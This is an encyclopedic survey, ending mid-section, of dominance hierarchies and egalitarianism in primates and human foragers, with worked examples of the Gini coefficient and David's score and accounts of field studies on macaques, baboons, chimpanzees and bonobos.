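# Dominance hierarchies and egalitarianism in social animals and human societies

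## Dominance, equality and the question of what keeps societies equal

A dominance hierarchy ranks the members of a group by who gives way to whom. Many monkeys and apes live in one, and so, in a looser sense, do the subjects of a king. Some human societies have almost no such hierarchy. In small bands of mobile hunter-gatherers, or foragers, nobody can order another household about, and the meat of a large animal is shared among the whole camp. Biologists, anthropologists, archaeologists, economists and philosophers have tried to explain the difference. Much of their disagreement is about whether equality lasts because the members of the group want it, or only because the weak can still make trouble for the strong.

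### Dominance, coalitions and the despotic scale

One individual dominates another if it consistently wins their conflicts and the other comes to yield, mostly without a fight. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1999) describes how wild chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania yield. A subordinate crouches, flattens its hair, bares its teeth in a fear-grin and gives a panting grunt, often doing several of these at once, to make clear that it is not a challenger. Together, these relationships between pairs form a ranking, with an "alpha" at the top. The ranking's steepness, meaning how much winning success differs between neighboring ranks, varies widely between species.

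Size does not determine a chimpanzee's rank. When Boehm worked at Gombe in the 1980s, the largest adult male, Jomeo, ranked near the bottom, and the alpha, Goblin, was small. A weaker chimpanzee can compensate by forming a coalition, in which two or more individuals act together against another in a conflict. A coalition that lasts is called an alliance. Males often bring down an alpha this way. One partner then becomes alpha, and the other either stays on as his ally or looks for someone to help unseat him.

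Among chimpanzees, coalitions mostly change who is on top. Boehm's central idea is that humans also use them to keep anyone from getting there. In a mobile band, nearly all the adults unite against any member who starts to bully or give orders, and they stop his rise by leveling, which includes ridicule, ostracism and occasionally execution. On his account, they must work constantly to stay equal. Boehm, who searched the records of hundreds of bands and tribes for cases of leveling, calls this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy because the ordinary members jointly dominate any would-be leader.

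Biologists compare whole groups on a scale from despotic, where the highest-ranking animals get most of the food, mates and ultimately offspring, to egalitarian, where these benefits are spread about evenly. Boehm uses the version of the scale that the biologist Sandra Vehrencamp set out in 1983. How much high-ranking animals can take from a subordinate depends largely on what it could get by leaving. Neighboring chimpanzees will kill a strange male on sight, so a low-ranking male has nowhere to go, and his superiors can take a lot from him without driving him away. Boehm puts chimpanzees and gorillas near the despotic end and bonobos somewhat further from it. His example of the egalitarian end is squirrel monkeys, whose males seldom fight inside their own troop.

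Surprisingly, he places mobile foragers between bonobos and chimpanzees, and nearer the chimpanzees. Men in bands kill one another over women, and the whole group punishes offenders harshly, which is also a form of dominance. Food may therefore be divided evenly in a troop because no one much wants more than the rest, or in a camp because several people do and the others stop them. An observer who looked only at the shares could not tell which explanation was correct.

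### Measuring inequality, and inequality of what

The usual measure of uneven shares is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Suppose five foragers hold 20 kilograms of meat between them, in portions of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Five people make ten pairs. Take the gap between the two portions in each pair, and the ten gaps add up to 40 kilograms, an average of 4. The average portion happens to be 4 kilograms as well. Then:

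Gini = average gap ÷ (2 × average portion) = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5

If everyone received an equal portion, there would be no gaps and the coefficient would be 0. If one person took all 20 kilograms, four of the ten gaps would be 20 and the other six would be 0, so the average gap would be 8 and the coefficient would be 1. Many published figures come from a slightly different formula that also pairs each person with himself. It gives 0.4 for this camp and can never exceed 0.8 with five people. The difference between the formulas is negligible for a nation but matters for a very small group.

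Portions of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12 also give a coefficient of 0.5, though a society of four equals and one rich man is different from one in which each person ranks above the next. The coefficient also doesn't separate luck from power, since the person with 10 kilograms may have shot an antelope that morning. Smith, Smith and Codding make this point in *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* (2023), and they reserve "inequality" for differences that the structure of a society imposes. They also distinguish achieved inequality, which comes and goes with a person's strength, skill or age, from institutionalized inequality, which comes from inheritance or office, as in an aristocracy or hereditary slavery.

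Philosophers who agree that equality matters still disagree about what should be equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) lists resources, opportunities and welfare among the candidates. For animals and small societies, it helps to distinguish equality of outcome (who ends up with how much), equality of political say (who takes part in decisions, and who can order whom about) and equality of opportunity to reproduce. A society can have one of these without the others. In Boehm's account, the Tolowa and the coastal Yurok of northern California had weak leaders and no one they had to obey, yet each family stored its own food and people competed openly for status. On the Pacific island of Tikopia, popular assemblies kept the chiefs in check and could depose them, but chiefs had more wives than other men and so, very likely, more children.

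Even the most famous egalitarian societies are equal only in some respects. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) reviewed the evidence on societies that anthropologists call egalitarian and found them often unequal in seven domains, including leadership, land, gender and reproduction. Older accounts most easily overlook inequality between men and women. Boehm acknowledges that the equals he describes are the "main political actors", usually adult male heads of households, and that these men may dominate their wives at home. Athens, where citizens were equal but slavery was practised, is the extreme case. Anthropologists who call a band egalitarian usually mean that differences in power and wealth are small among people of the same sex and similar age.

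Egalitarian societies can still be violent. The anthropologist Bruce Knauft, who lived with the Gebusi of New Guinea, reports in *Reconsidering Violence in Simple Human Societies* (1987) that they had no headmen and deferred to one another almost to excess, yet their homicide rate was among the highest on record. For the !Kung, Kalahari foragers whom a well-known book called "the harmless people", he cites 29.3 killings per 100,000 people a year, nearly three times the United States rate at the time. These populations are so small that a few deaths can change the rates substantially. But several of the most equal societies show the same pattern of long calm and little open rivalry, with violence that is often lethal when it occurs.

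### The U-shaped history

*Violence and Sociality in Human Evolution* (Knauft, Abler and colleagues 1991), an article by Knauft with comments by the others, describes a U-shaped history of hierarchy. Ape ancestors had steep hierarchies, a long period of egalitarian foraging bands followed, and hierarchy then returned with chiefs, kings and states. Boehm asked how a species could lose its taste for hierarchy for so long and then recover it so fast. He argues that humans never lost it, and that the same dispositions produced both arrangements, with the many dominating the few in the middle period and the few dominating the many before and after.

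The U is a hypothesis, and the evidence for its parts differs greatly in kind. The right arm, the rise of hierarchy, is the best documented. *The economics of early inequality* (2023) puts almost all humans in small mobile bands 15,000 years ago and the first states, in Mesopotamia and Egypt, at about 5,000 years ago. Between those dates, archaeologists find evidence of emerging ranks in richer graves and larger houses. The rise was not smooth. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, writing in New Humanist, insist that many of the first cities were robustly egalitarian. Nobody disputes that some steep hierarchies followed and eventually spread almost everywhere.

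Behavior does not fossilize, as *Whither dominance?* (2024) points out, so researchers have inferred how the common ancestor of humans and other apes behaved from watching living apes. If chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos are all fairly despotic, it is reasonable to infer that this ancestor was too, since that is the simplest guess. The inference is weaker if bonobos, whose females hold a great deal of power, are the better guide. Boehm relies on chimpanzees, and admits that he does so partly because they are better studied and are the species he knows.

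The evidence is weakest for the long period of equality before farming. Researchers have observed foragers only in the last few centuries, and they infer that people lived the same way for tens of thousands of years before farming. *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (Singh and Glowacki 2022) challenges that inference. It argues that recent foragers live mostly where farmers did not want to, far from the rich coasts and river valleys that supported large settled communities, and that states have long interfered with them. Early reports suggest that the !Kung, for example, had hereditary male leaders who owned the waterholes. From the 1920s, neighboring Tswana headmen took control of !Kung land with the backing of the state, and the authority of !Kung leaders declined. If that is right, part of the equality that anthropologists later recorded among the !Kung was a result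 of their subjugation.

Singh and Glowacki propose "diverse histories" in place of a long period of equality. In their account, some ancient foragers lived in small, equal bands and others in big, settled, unequal communities, depending on what the land and water offered. They list foragers with reduced mobility, many of them also unequal, from 34 regions of the world. Rich places could have mattered even if they were rare, because they held so many people. If 499 of 500 patches of equal size were as thinly populated as !Kung country and one was as crowded as the densest fishing settlements of New Guinea, about one person in four would live in the crowded patch.

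Their evidence for the deep past is also thin. The 27 African sites they map, from roughly 130,000 to 40,000 years ago, contain evidence that people lived off shellfish, fish and other dependable foods, but not that they had ranks. Most of the lavish burials that might indicate rank are European and less than 35,000 years old, and rising seas have covered the ancient coasts where better evidence might lie. So the diverse-histories model also relies on projecting from recent foragers onto ancient ones, though it uses a wider selection of recent groups. Smith and colleagues report that most anthropologists and archaeologists still think institutionalized inequality was rare before about 11,000 years ago. The evidence for the middle of the U supports little more than the claim that societies were often egalitarian, to an unknown extent.

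Even a perfect U-shaped pattern would not reveal its cause. *The economics of early inequality* lists the reasons anthropologists give for equality among mobile foragers, and only some of them concern power, such as the fact that anyone can get a weapon. Foragers also have little to hoard and no good way to store it, wild food is open to all, and sharing insures them against a bad week's hunting. People might divide their food evenly for these economic reasons even if they neither valued fairness nor feared one another.

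### Two views and a mixed one

On the convergence view, intelligent social beings tend to arrive at egalitarian fairness and keep it. The closest claim in the research literature is narrower and covers only humans. In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) write that many anthropologists and economists believe people everywhere have strong preferences for equality, for others as well as for themselves, with deep evolutionary roots. Their experiment with Hadza foragers in Tanzania went against this belief, as participants minded inequality mainly when it put them at a disadvantage. Extending the claim from humans to any intelligent social species requires a further argument, for instance that enough intelligence lets anyone see that their own interests are not special.

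On the power-parity view, egalitarian fairness lasts only while the weaker can, alone or together, resist or leave the stronger. This requires only that no one be stronger than the rest combined, not that everyone be equally strong. Boehm comes close to this view when he writes that the rank and file must go on dominating the strong if they are to stay equal. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden also come close with their new definition, which calls a society egalitarian when circumstances let most people secure their own food, status and autonomy. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, show that the mechanism could work in principle. The individuals in their simulation want only to dominate and to avoid being dominated, yet once they can gossip they form coalitions, and the whole population ends up sharing power. So equality alone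 is not evidence that people are fair-minded. Laws (2022), in *Egalitarianism*, asks whether real foragers are equal because they share certain values or because "mutual vulnerability" compels them, and finds that anthropologists have argued both ways.

Both views predict the same thing in an ordinary band, where everyone is armed, able to move and watched by neighbors. Their predictions differ when one of those conditions doesn't hold.

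One member of a society might become much stronger than all the others combined, for example through a new weapon or a hired guard. If he values fairness for its own sake, he will keep taking an ordinary share, and so will whoever inherits his position. If the balance of power was restraining him, his share will start to grow as soon as both sides see that resistance would fail. This may happen without a fight, because people who expect to lose give way beforehand.

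The convergence view predicts no particular change when leaving becomes harder, while the power-parity view predicts that a leader will take more, up to the point where his followers would be better off leaving anyway. Early Egypt is a common example. *Farming left us better fed but not necessarily better led*, in The Conversation, explains that foragers could leave a bad leader and join another band, but farmers in a narrow irrigated valley had desert on either side and years of labor in their fields. The case is only suggestive, because the Nile also gave rulers far more grain to take. A clean test requires the difficulty of leaving to change while wealth stays the same.

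A forager who finds honey alone in the bush can carry it home or eat it there. He should carry most of it home if he shares out of conviction, and eat it there if he shares out of fear of the others. Laws notes that people in sharing societies do hide things, and that demand sharing, in which those with less ask for a part, works only for things others know about. This concealment is evidence against the strongest form of the convergence view, but not against the idea that people care somewhat about fairness. Honest behavior in private is also hard to interpret, because a person who has always lived among observant neighbors may never quite believe that he is alone.

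Many researchers would prefer an intermediate position, in which fairness begins in parity and people later internalize it, coming to want what they once had to accept. This can happen within a lifetime, as children absorb the rules of the camp, or over many generations through natural selection. Boehm argues that it happened through selection, as thousands of generations of leveling held down bullies and free-riders and so gave genuinely altruistic traits a chance to spread. He concedes that he has no conclusive evidence. Singh and Glowacki see a problem with any account of a long egalitarian past like this one. If bands punished domineering people so severely for so long, it is odd that humans still seek dominance so readily, even in egalitarian bands.

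The mixed position differs from the other two mainly over time. It predicts that the strong will still hold back for a while after parity ends, out of habit or conscience. If their fairness was only learned, this restraint should fade as new generations grow up without anyone to enforce it, but some should survive if the fairness is partly innate. Ten years of fair treatment by a ruler would fit both the convergence view and the mixed one, so distinguishing them requires looking at how his grandchildren behave.

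## Comparisons across primate species: what makes a hierarchy steep

Other primates can help test these views, because even closely related species can differ sharply in how much rank matters. *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups* (Spicher, Huchard and Lukas, 2026) contrasts two macaques. Female rhesus macaques follow strict rules of submission and rarely reconcile after a fight, while female Tonkean macaques, from the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, often hit back when attacked and often reconcile afterwards. Since the 1960s, primatologists have tried to explain such differences by food and predators. If they are right, equality among monkeys may depend mostly on the food supply and have little to do with a preference for fairness or the power to resist.

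### Measuring steepness

Researchers calculate steepness from a table of who beat whom. Suppose a group has four females, and each pair clashes ten times. Each row below gives one female's wins, and the last column adds up the proportions of contests she won against each opponent.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Sum of proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 9 | 10 | 2.7 |
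| B | 2 | – | 7 | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 3 | – | 8 | 1.2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | 0.3 |

The usual way to turn such a table into a ranking is David's score, which takes account of whom an animal beat as well as how often she won:

David's score = w + w₂ − l − l₂

The term w is the sum in the last column. The term w₂ is the same sum with each proportion multiplied by the opponent's w, so that beating a strong opponent counts for more. The terms l and l₂ are the corresponding sums for losses, with l₂ weighted by the opponent's l. For A, w is 2.7 and w₂ is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 1.0 × 0.3 = 2.82. Her l is 0.3, and her l₂ is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.42. Her score is 2.7 + 2.82 − 0.3 − 0.42 = 4.8. The others get 1.2, −1.2 and −4.8.

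To compare groups of different sizes, researchers add N(N − 1)/2 to each score and divide by N, the number of animals. With four animals, that means adding 6 and dividing by 4, which gives 2.7, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.3. These equal the sums in the last column because every pair has met. The extra terms in the score affect the result only when some pairs have never met.

Steepness is the slope of the best straight line through these scores when the animals stand in rank order, ignoring the minus sign:

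Steepness = (1.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1.2 − 1.5 × 0.3) ÷ 5 = 0.78

The slope would be 1 if the higher-ranking female won every contest, and 0 if every female won half of her contests. If each female instead wins six contests in ten against anyone below her, the scores become 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, and the steepness falls to 0.2. The order from A to D stays the same, so a group can have a clear ranking even when rank has little effect on who wins.

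A simpler measure is directional consistency. It is the number of contests won by each pair's usual winner minus the number of upsets, all divided by the total number of contests. The first group had 51 such wins and 9 upsets, so its consistency is (51 − 9) ÷ 60 = 0.7.

Field data are patchy. If two monkeys have met only once, the proportion of contests each has won is 0 or 1, which is weak evidence of which one is dominant. A common version of David's score therefore moves these proportions toward one half, so that a single win counts as 0.75. Newer methods use Elo ratings, which were developed for chess and which rise for the winner and fall for the loser after each contest.

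### From food to hierarchy

The best-known explanation of why some hierarchies are steeper than others is the socioecological model. Richard Wrangham proposed it in 1980, Carel van Schaik extended it in 1989, and Sterck, Watts and van Schaik worked it out in detail in *The evolution of female social relationships in nonhuman primates* (1997). The model deals with females, on the reasoning that food limits how many young a female can raise, while males compete mainly for mates.

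A monkey that is active by day is safer from predators in a group, because more eyes spot a leopard sooner and any one animal is less likely to be caught. But the members of a group eat the same food, and how they compete for it depends on how it is distributed. If the food is thinly scattered, or comes in patches large enough for the whole group, they face scramble competition, in which each animal loses what the others have already eaten but none gains by fighting. If the food comes in rich clumps too small for the whole group, they face contest competition, in which a strong animal can drive the others off and keep a clump for herself.

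Contests can also break out between neighboring groups. Sterck and colleagues combine the two levels and predict four types of female society:

| Type | Contests within the group | Contests between groups | Females stay in their birth group? | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal-Egalitarian | Weak | Weak | No | Vague or absent |
| Resident-Egalitarian | Weak | Strong | Yes | Vague or absent |
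| Resident-Nepotistic | Strong | Weak | Yes | Despotic, by family |
| Resident-Nepotistic-Tolerant | Strong | Strong | Yes | By family, but tolerant |

When contests within the group are strong, a female needs allies, and her relatives are the most reliable ones. Mothers, daughters and sisters back one another and end up in neighboring ranks, which is what "nepotistic" means here. A female who leaves loses those allies and meets hostile residents wherever she goes, so females stay. Groups then grow past their best size before they split, and the crowding makes the contests stronger. When contests within the group are weak, females gain little from alliances and lose little by moving to another group.

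When groups often fight over food, every female gains if her group wins a patch, whether or not she fought for it, so each has an incentive to let others fight. Sterck and colleagues argue that females solve this problem by living with relatives, and that this is why they stay in the group they were born in even when its hierarchy is egalitarian.

The tolerant type matters most for the question of power. The food is worth monopolizing, but the dominants need subordinates' help to defend it against neighboring groups. A low-ranking female who seldom gets to eat has little reason to join the fight, so a dominant who takes too much risks losing her support and may do better by letting subordinates feed. These subordinates can't beat the dominants or easily leave, but they can withhold their help. That fits the power-parity view if resistance includes refusing to help. It also implies that the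 tolerance would disappear if the dominants could defend the food alone.

In the two egalitarian types, females have even shares because one could gain little by taking from another. Sterck and colleagues put female chimpanzees in the Dispersal-Egalitarian type, although Boehm places the species near the despotic end of his scale. The two judgments are compatible, since Boehm was looking mainly at males. Female chimpanzees show formal submission to males but not to one another.

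### How well the model does

The most persuasive evidence that food distribution shapes hierarchies comes from close relatives whose food is distributed differently. Squirrel monkeys in Peru and Costa Rica live in groups of similar size, eat similar diets and face similar predators. The Peruvian species feeds in fairly large fruit trees, and its females form family-based hierarchies. The Costa Rican species feeds mostly in wide stands of small trees with tiny crops, and its females have no clear ranking and leave their birth groups. Contests over food were more than 70 times as common in Peru. Savanna baboons show a similar contrast. Females in an East African population with clumped food drove one another off food 61 times as often as females in a mountain population with widely scattered food. The mountain females had no clear hierarchy and formed no coalitions.

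Primate hierarchies adjust only partly when conditions change. Female hamadryas baboons normally lack strong dominance relationships. When researchers concentrated their food in a small area, the females formed a linear hierarchy, but attacks still went both ways and no formal submission developed. So differences between species probably have some causes that predate the current food supply.

Some Hanuman langurs, leaf-eating monkeys of South Asia, provide more direct evidence about how the option to leave a group affects hierarchy. Where people have broken up the forest and removed predators, the langurs live at high density, resident females resist newcomers, and moving to another group seems not to be worthwhile. Females there form linear hierarchies in which rank strongly affects how many young they raise, but they don't form the family alliances that the model predicts. The steeper hierarchy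 fits the power-parity view, which predicts this where nobody can leave. It isn't a clean test, because crowding also makes groups larger and increases competition for food.

Sterck and colleagues added this crowding effect to the model, along with the risk that males will kill infants. That risk helps explain why female mountain gorillas stay with males despite having few predators. These additions make the model more realistic but also harder to refute. The tolerant type has the least evidence. In 1997 there was only one detailed field study of such a species, a Sulawesi macaque, and nobody had measured how much contests between its groups mattered relative to contests within them.

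Hand-picked pairs can make a theory look stronger than it is, so a broader test is more informative. Koenig, Scarry and colleagues (2013), in *Variation in grouping patterns, mating systems, and social structure*, collected data on 22 wild groups, each with at least six adult females, from 16 primate species. If the model is right, females who fight more often should also have more one-sided relationships. Koenig and colleagues compared the rate of aggression with directional consistency and found no significant link overall. Aggression accounted for about 10 percent of the variation, and the result hardly changed when they allowed for shared ancestry.

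Ancestry made a large difference. Macaques, baboons and their relatives had very consistent relationships whether they fought much or little, while leaf monkeys and South American monkeys had the least consistent ones. Biologists call such a jump between lineages a grade shift. When Koenig and colleagues separated the macaque and baboon lineage from the other species, more aggression went with more consistency in both groups. They concluded that the model may work within lineages but not across them.

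That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Neither of the separate trends quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the second group of eight combined South American monkeys, leaf monkeys and an ape, which do not form a single lineage. The evidence that ancestry influences steepness is stronger. *Hierarchical steepness and phylogenetic models* (2012) likewise found that related macaque species had similarly steep hierarchies even though their living conditions differed.

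Koenig and colleagues also had no data on food, the cause proposed in the model. Earlier researchers often used diet as a substitute, expecting fruit-eaters to fight and leaf-eaters to live peacefully, but leaf-eating primates turned out to contest food about as much. In *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, Gautam and Vidya (2023) measured the food itself for female Asian elephants in southern India. They cut and weighed grass from hundreds of one-meter squares in an open grassland richer than the surrounding forest. As the model predicts, clans clashed more in the grassland than in the forest. But the model failed for hierarchy within groups, the part that concerns equality, because aggression within clans increased with the size of the party and not with the patchiness of the grass.

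### Steep hierarchies and unequal shares

All of this assumes that winning fights brings benefits. If it does, a steep hierarchy should also be despotic. Huang, Arlet and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*. They assembled 153 correlations from 64 groups of 27 species. Each was between the animals' ranks within one group and something that matters for reproduction: births, infant survival, matings or food. They asked whether the correlation was stronger in groups with steeper hierarchies.

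Huang and colleagues calculated steepness in four ways, each with two ways of expressing rank, and steepness did not improve the prediction in any of the eight analyses. Restricting the data to the 99 points from groups with a clearly linear hierarchy made no difference. Other studies show that high rank is often beneficial, but this result undermines the assumption that it is more beneficial where the strong win more reliably.

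Huang and colleagues suggest that subordinates can get around a dominant who always wins by feeding elsewhere, trading grooming for access, or forming coalitions. A dominant may also find that guarding everything takes more effort than it is worth. If so, a subordinate can lose nearly every fight and still eat reasonably well, which makes it hard to infer the division of benefits from wins and losses.

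Another possible explanation is that steepness is hard to measure. Huang and colleagues doubted this because their four methods agreed, but a study by Spicher and colleagues gives more reason for concern. Spicher's team compiled 156 tables of wins and losses, 99 for females and 57 for males, from 38 species of monkeys and apes. The average estimated steepness was 0.82 for males and 0.83 for females, although many biologists had expected male hierarchies to be steeper because males compete for mates and often injure one another. Among the 17 species with data on both sexes, males and females of the same species differed in steepness no more than males and females paired at random from different species. Steepness also did not depend on which sex dominated the other.

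The measurements depended on how researchers had collected their data. Hierarchies came out steeper when observers had recorded more contests and less steep when many pairs had no recorded contest. Directional consistency fell as the number of recorded contests rose. That last pattern could have hidden a real effect from Koenig and colleagues, since animals that fight more usually give observers more fights to record. Very few hierarchies of either sex scored below 0.5. Species may well differ in steepness, as rhesus and Tonkean macaques seem to, but a moderate difference in published steepness between two groups may come from differences in fieldwork.

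### Two natural experiments

Comparisons between species can't separate the effects of present conditions from those of ancestry, but a sudden change in one population's environment can, because the animals stay the same. In September 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed 63 percent of the vegetation on Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico that is home to about 1,500 rhesus macaques. Temperatures there now regularly exceed 40°C, and shade, which is about 7°C cooler, became scarce. In *Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties*, Testard, Shergold and colleagues (2024) expected the macaques, which are among the most despotic primates, to fight over the shade.

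The macaques instead became more tolerant of one another. Using ten years of observations on 790 adults, Testard and colleagues found that their tendency to be within two meters of each other more than tripled in the first year after the storm. It remained above the old level through 2022, while aggression stayed below its old level. The monkeys gathered more not only under the same trees but also in the cool of the morning, often in the open. Tolerance now helped them survive. After the storm, every 13 or so additional companions went with a 43 percent lower risk of death, whereas the number of companions had made no detectable difference before.

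Tolerance in this species therefore depends on circumstances, and scarcity need not make a society harsher. One possible reason is that a monkey can share shade, unlike fruit, without losing much of it. The macaques could behave this way without caring about equality, as long as they benefited from company. Testard and colleagues measured closeness and aggression rather than steepness, so the hierarchy may have been as steep as before.

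Forest Troop, a group of olive baboons in Kenya's Masai Mara, lived near a tourist lodge with a garbage pit. Its more aggressive males went there each morning to compete with another troop for scraps. In 1983, infected meat in the pit started an outbreak of tuberculosis that killed all of these males, who made up 46 percent of the troop's adult males, but no other members of the troop. Sapolsky and Share (2004) report in *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* that the survivors were unusually mild, and that the troop was still unusual a decade later, although by then every adult male had come from elsewhere.

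Forest Troop still had a hierarchy after the outbreak. Between 1993 and 1996, top males held their position for about a year, as they did in another troop and in Forest Troop before the outbreak. Males of neighboring rank reversed their order about as often, and the overall rate of aggression was similar. But males fought mostly with rivals close to them in rank, harassed the weakest less and attacked females less often. Low-ranking males also lacked the raised stress hormones that Sapolsky and Share had found in such males before the outbreak.

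New males arrived about as aggressive as newcomers elsewhere, but the females groomed them much sooner, and they gradually adopted the troop's behavior. Females now outnumbered males by two to one, which may have helped preserve the change but doesn't explain it alone. Sapolsky and Share checked published data on five other troops with at least that ratio, and those troops behaved like ordinary baboons.

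Forest Troop is the best animal case for the mixed position described earlier, in which restraint lasts after the conditions that produced it have ended. But the later observations cover ten males in one troop, and only five of the newcomers had known arrival dates. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source* (2004), doubted that a single study without experiments could settle how the behavior passed to new males. Sapolsky and Share suspected that one aggressive male who exploited the others' mildness, or many newcomers arriving together, could destroy the culture, but the troop had faced neither.

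### Where humans fall

People and other mammals can be compared by how unevenly they reproduce. In *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023) gathered records on 80,223 people in 90 societies, past and present, and on 49 other mammal species. Unlike the Gini coefficient, their index accounts for the inequality that chance alone would produce. It is 0 when offspring are distributed as expected by chance, positive when the distribution is more uneven and negative when it is more even.

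Reproduction is moderately more equal among men than among males of the average mammal, and among women it is near the average for females. The difference in inequality between men and women is small. Humans are still well within the mammalian range. Monogamy does not guarantee equal reproduction. The eight monogamous mammals in the sample had very uneven reproduction in both sexes, probably because only animals with plenty of food or other resources raise any young.

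Leveling could explain the relative equality among men, but Ross and colleagues give more weight to children's needs. Human children depend heavily on both parents. A man who takes a second wife must divide his land, cattle or labor between two families, so he gains less from her than a male that provides nothing gains from a second mate. In keeping with this, men's reproduction in the 14 societies where polygyny was common was much more equal than that of males in polygynous mammals. Marriage rules may matter too, but men's reproduction was not significantly more equal in societies that required monogamy than in those that allowed polygyny.

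Reproductive inequality also hardly differed between foragers, gardeners, herders, farmers and people in market economies. If it closely followed political hierarchy, it should have risen clearly when steep ranks returned after foraging. One reason it didn't may be that monogamy was the rule in 11 of the 16 farming societies and in all nine market ones. The averages also cover whole communities, so a few men with exceptionally large harems would barely change them. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such harems existed in some populations and social classes.

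## Chimpanzees and bonobos: field studies of coalitions and power

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives, separated by the Congo River for roughly one to two million years. Males are larger than females in both species, yet a grown male chimpanzee dominates every female in his community, while female bonobos often outrank males. Because the two species share so much ancestry, fewer differences between them could explain this contrast, and field researchers have looked closely at how each sex uses coalitions.

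### How chimpanzee males gain and hold rank

Male chimpanzees normally spend their whole lives in the community where they grew up. The alpha tends to be the most aggressive male, but he also needs allies. Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues (2021) report in *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* that 12 of the 36 males at Gombe who lived to at least 16 became alpha at some point.

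Their study used genetic data to identify the fathers of 56 infants over 34 years. Among males who were not alpha, those who often groomed and kept company with the alpha fathered more infants than others of similar age and rank, probably because the alpha let his supporters mate. A close bond with the second-ranking male brought no such benefit. Males with many close companions also fathered more infants. They tended to form coalitions with males who did not side with one another, which may have let them bargain with both sides.

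Alphas fathered 20 percent of the infants, and males at each rank from second to tenth fathered about 7 to 10 percent. An alpha who relies on allies may have to let them mate with some females, much as dominant macaques may tolerate subordinates whose help they need against neighboring groups. But he may also be unable to guard every female. Feldblum and colleagues acknowledge that it is often difficult to tell a concession from a failure of control.

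### When chimpanzees turn on one of their own

Boehm argued that chimpanzees sometimes single out bullies for lethal attack, and that the ape ancestors of humans very likely did something similar. If he is right, the origins of leveling go back millions of years. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) reviewed the 13 cases Boehm had collected of chimpanzees ganging up on an adult male of their own group. Seven of the victims died at once or within days.

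The attacks mostly favored the powerful. The alpha won seven of the ten cases that involved him and lost the other three. In every case, the male who was alpha afterwards, whether new or continuing, had led the attack. Wrangham concluded that these attacks "are not levelling mechanisms", since each one left a dominant male in charge.

*Death of the Alpha* describes the killing of Pimu, an alpha chimpanzee at Mahale in Tanzania. It is the first published account of a coalition killing the sitting alpha of its own community. Pimu was grooming a rival when he bit the rival's hand for no obvious reason, and the two fought. Four other males, two of them former alphas, then attacked the wounded Pimu on and off for more than two hours, although two males defended him to some extent. Alofu, who led the attack, became the new alpha. The hierarchy had been stable for months, so the attackers were probably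 seizing an opportunity.

Wrangham thinks planning distinguishes human killings from chimpanzee killings. Human foragers can agree beforehand that a bully should die, which requires language, and then have him ambushed at little risk. Chimpanzee attacks seem to develop on the spot. In four of the five attacks that observers saw from the start, the victim had walked up to his attackers. The sample is small, however, and observers knew of three of the 13 cases only from the aftermath.

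One of those three concerns a male who had already lost power. Foudouko was alpha at Fongoli in Senegal from early 2005 until September 2007. In *Intragroup Lethal Aggression in West African Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus)*, Pruetz, Ontl and colleagues (2017) describe how he then spent more than five years on the edge of the community. He returned now and then, usually with one or two males who tolerated him, while others apparently chased him away. In June 2013 the researchers found him dead with gashes on his limbs and side. Other chimpanzees hit and dragged his body for hours, and an older female ate some of it.

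Nobody saw the killing of Foudouko, a former alpha male, so its motive is uncertain. In *Chimps' behavior following death disturbing* (2017), Pruetz suggests that younger males may have feared he would try to regain power. That would resemble leveling, except that the group still had an alpha. National Geographic's *In Rare Killing, Chimpanzees Cannibalize Former Leader* (2017) adds that one of Foudouko's old allies was later driven out. Another ally, David, remained alpha but had been attacked several times.

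Such killings are rare. Pruetz and colleagues cite a survey of 426 years of chimpanzee observation that found only nine cases, some of them inferred, in which chimpanzees killed a weaned member of their own community. Leaving the community is dangerous for a lone male, and can be even with many companions. The largest known community, at Ngogo in Uganda, had split in two by 2018. The University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026) reports that one of the new groups then repeatedly attacked the other, and that at least 24 chimpanzees have died.

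### Who yields to whom among bonobos

Female bonobos leave their birth community in adolescence, so the adult females in a community are mostly unrelated. Males stay, often near their mothers. Females are smaller than males and have few relatives nearby to support them, which makes their power hard to explain.

*Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines records from six wild communities at three sites in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The records cover 30 community-years (a community-year is one community observed for one year) and contain 1,786 conflicts between a male and a female. The researchers counted an animal as the winner when its opponent fled, moved aside or walked away.

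Females won 61 percent of these conflicts, but the figure varied from 18 percent in one community in 2016 to 100 percent in another in 1998. The researchers also ranked the animals by David's score in a smaller set of 15 community-years from five communities. The average female outranked 70 percent of the males, and in one year every female in one community outranked every male. Still, a female held the top rank in only 47 percent of community-years.

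### Three explanations for female power

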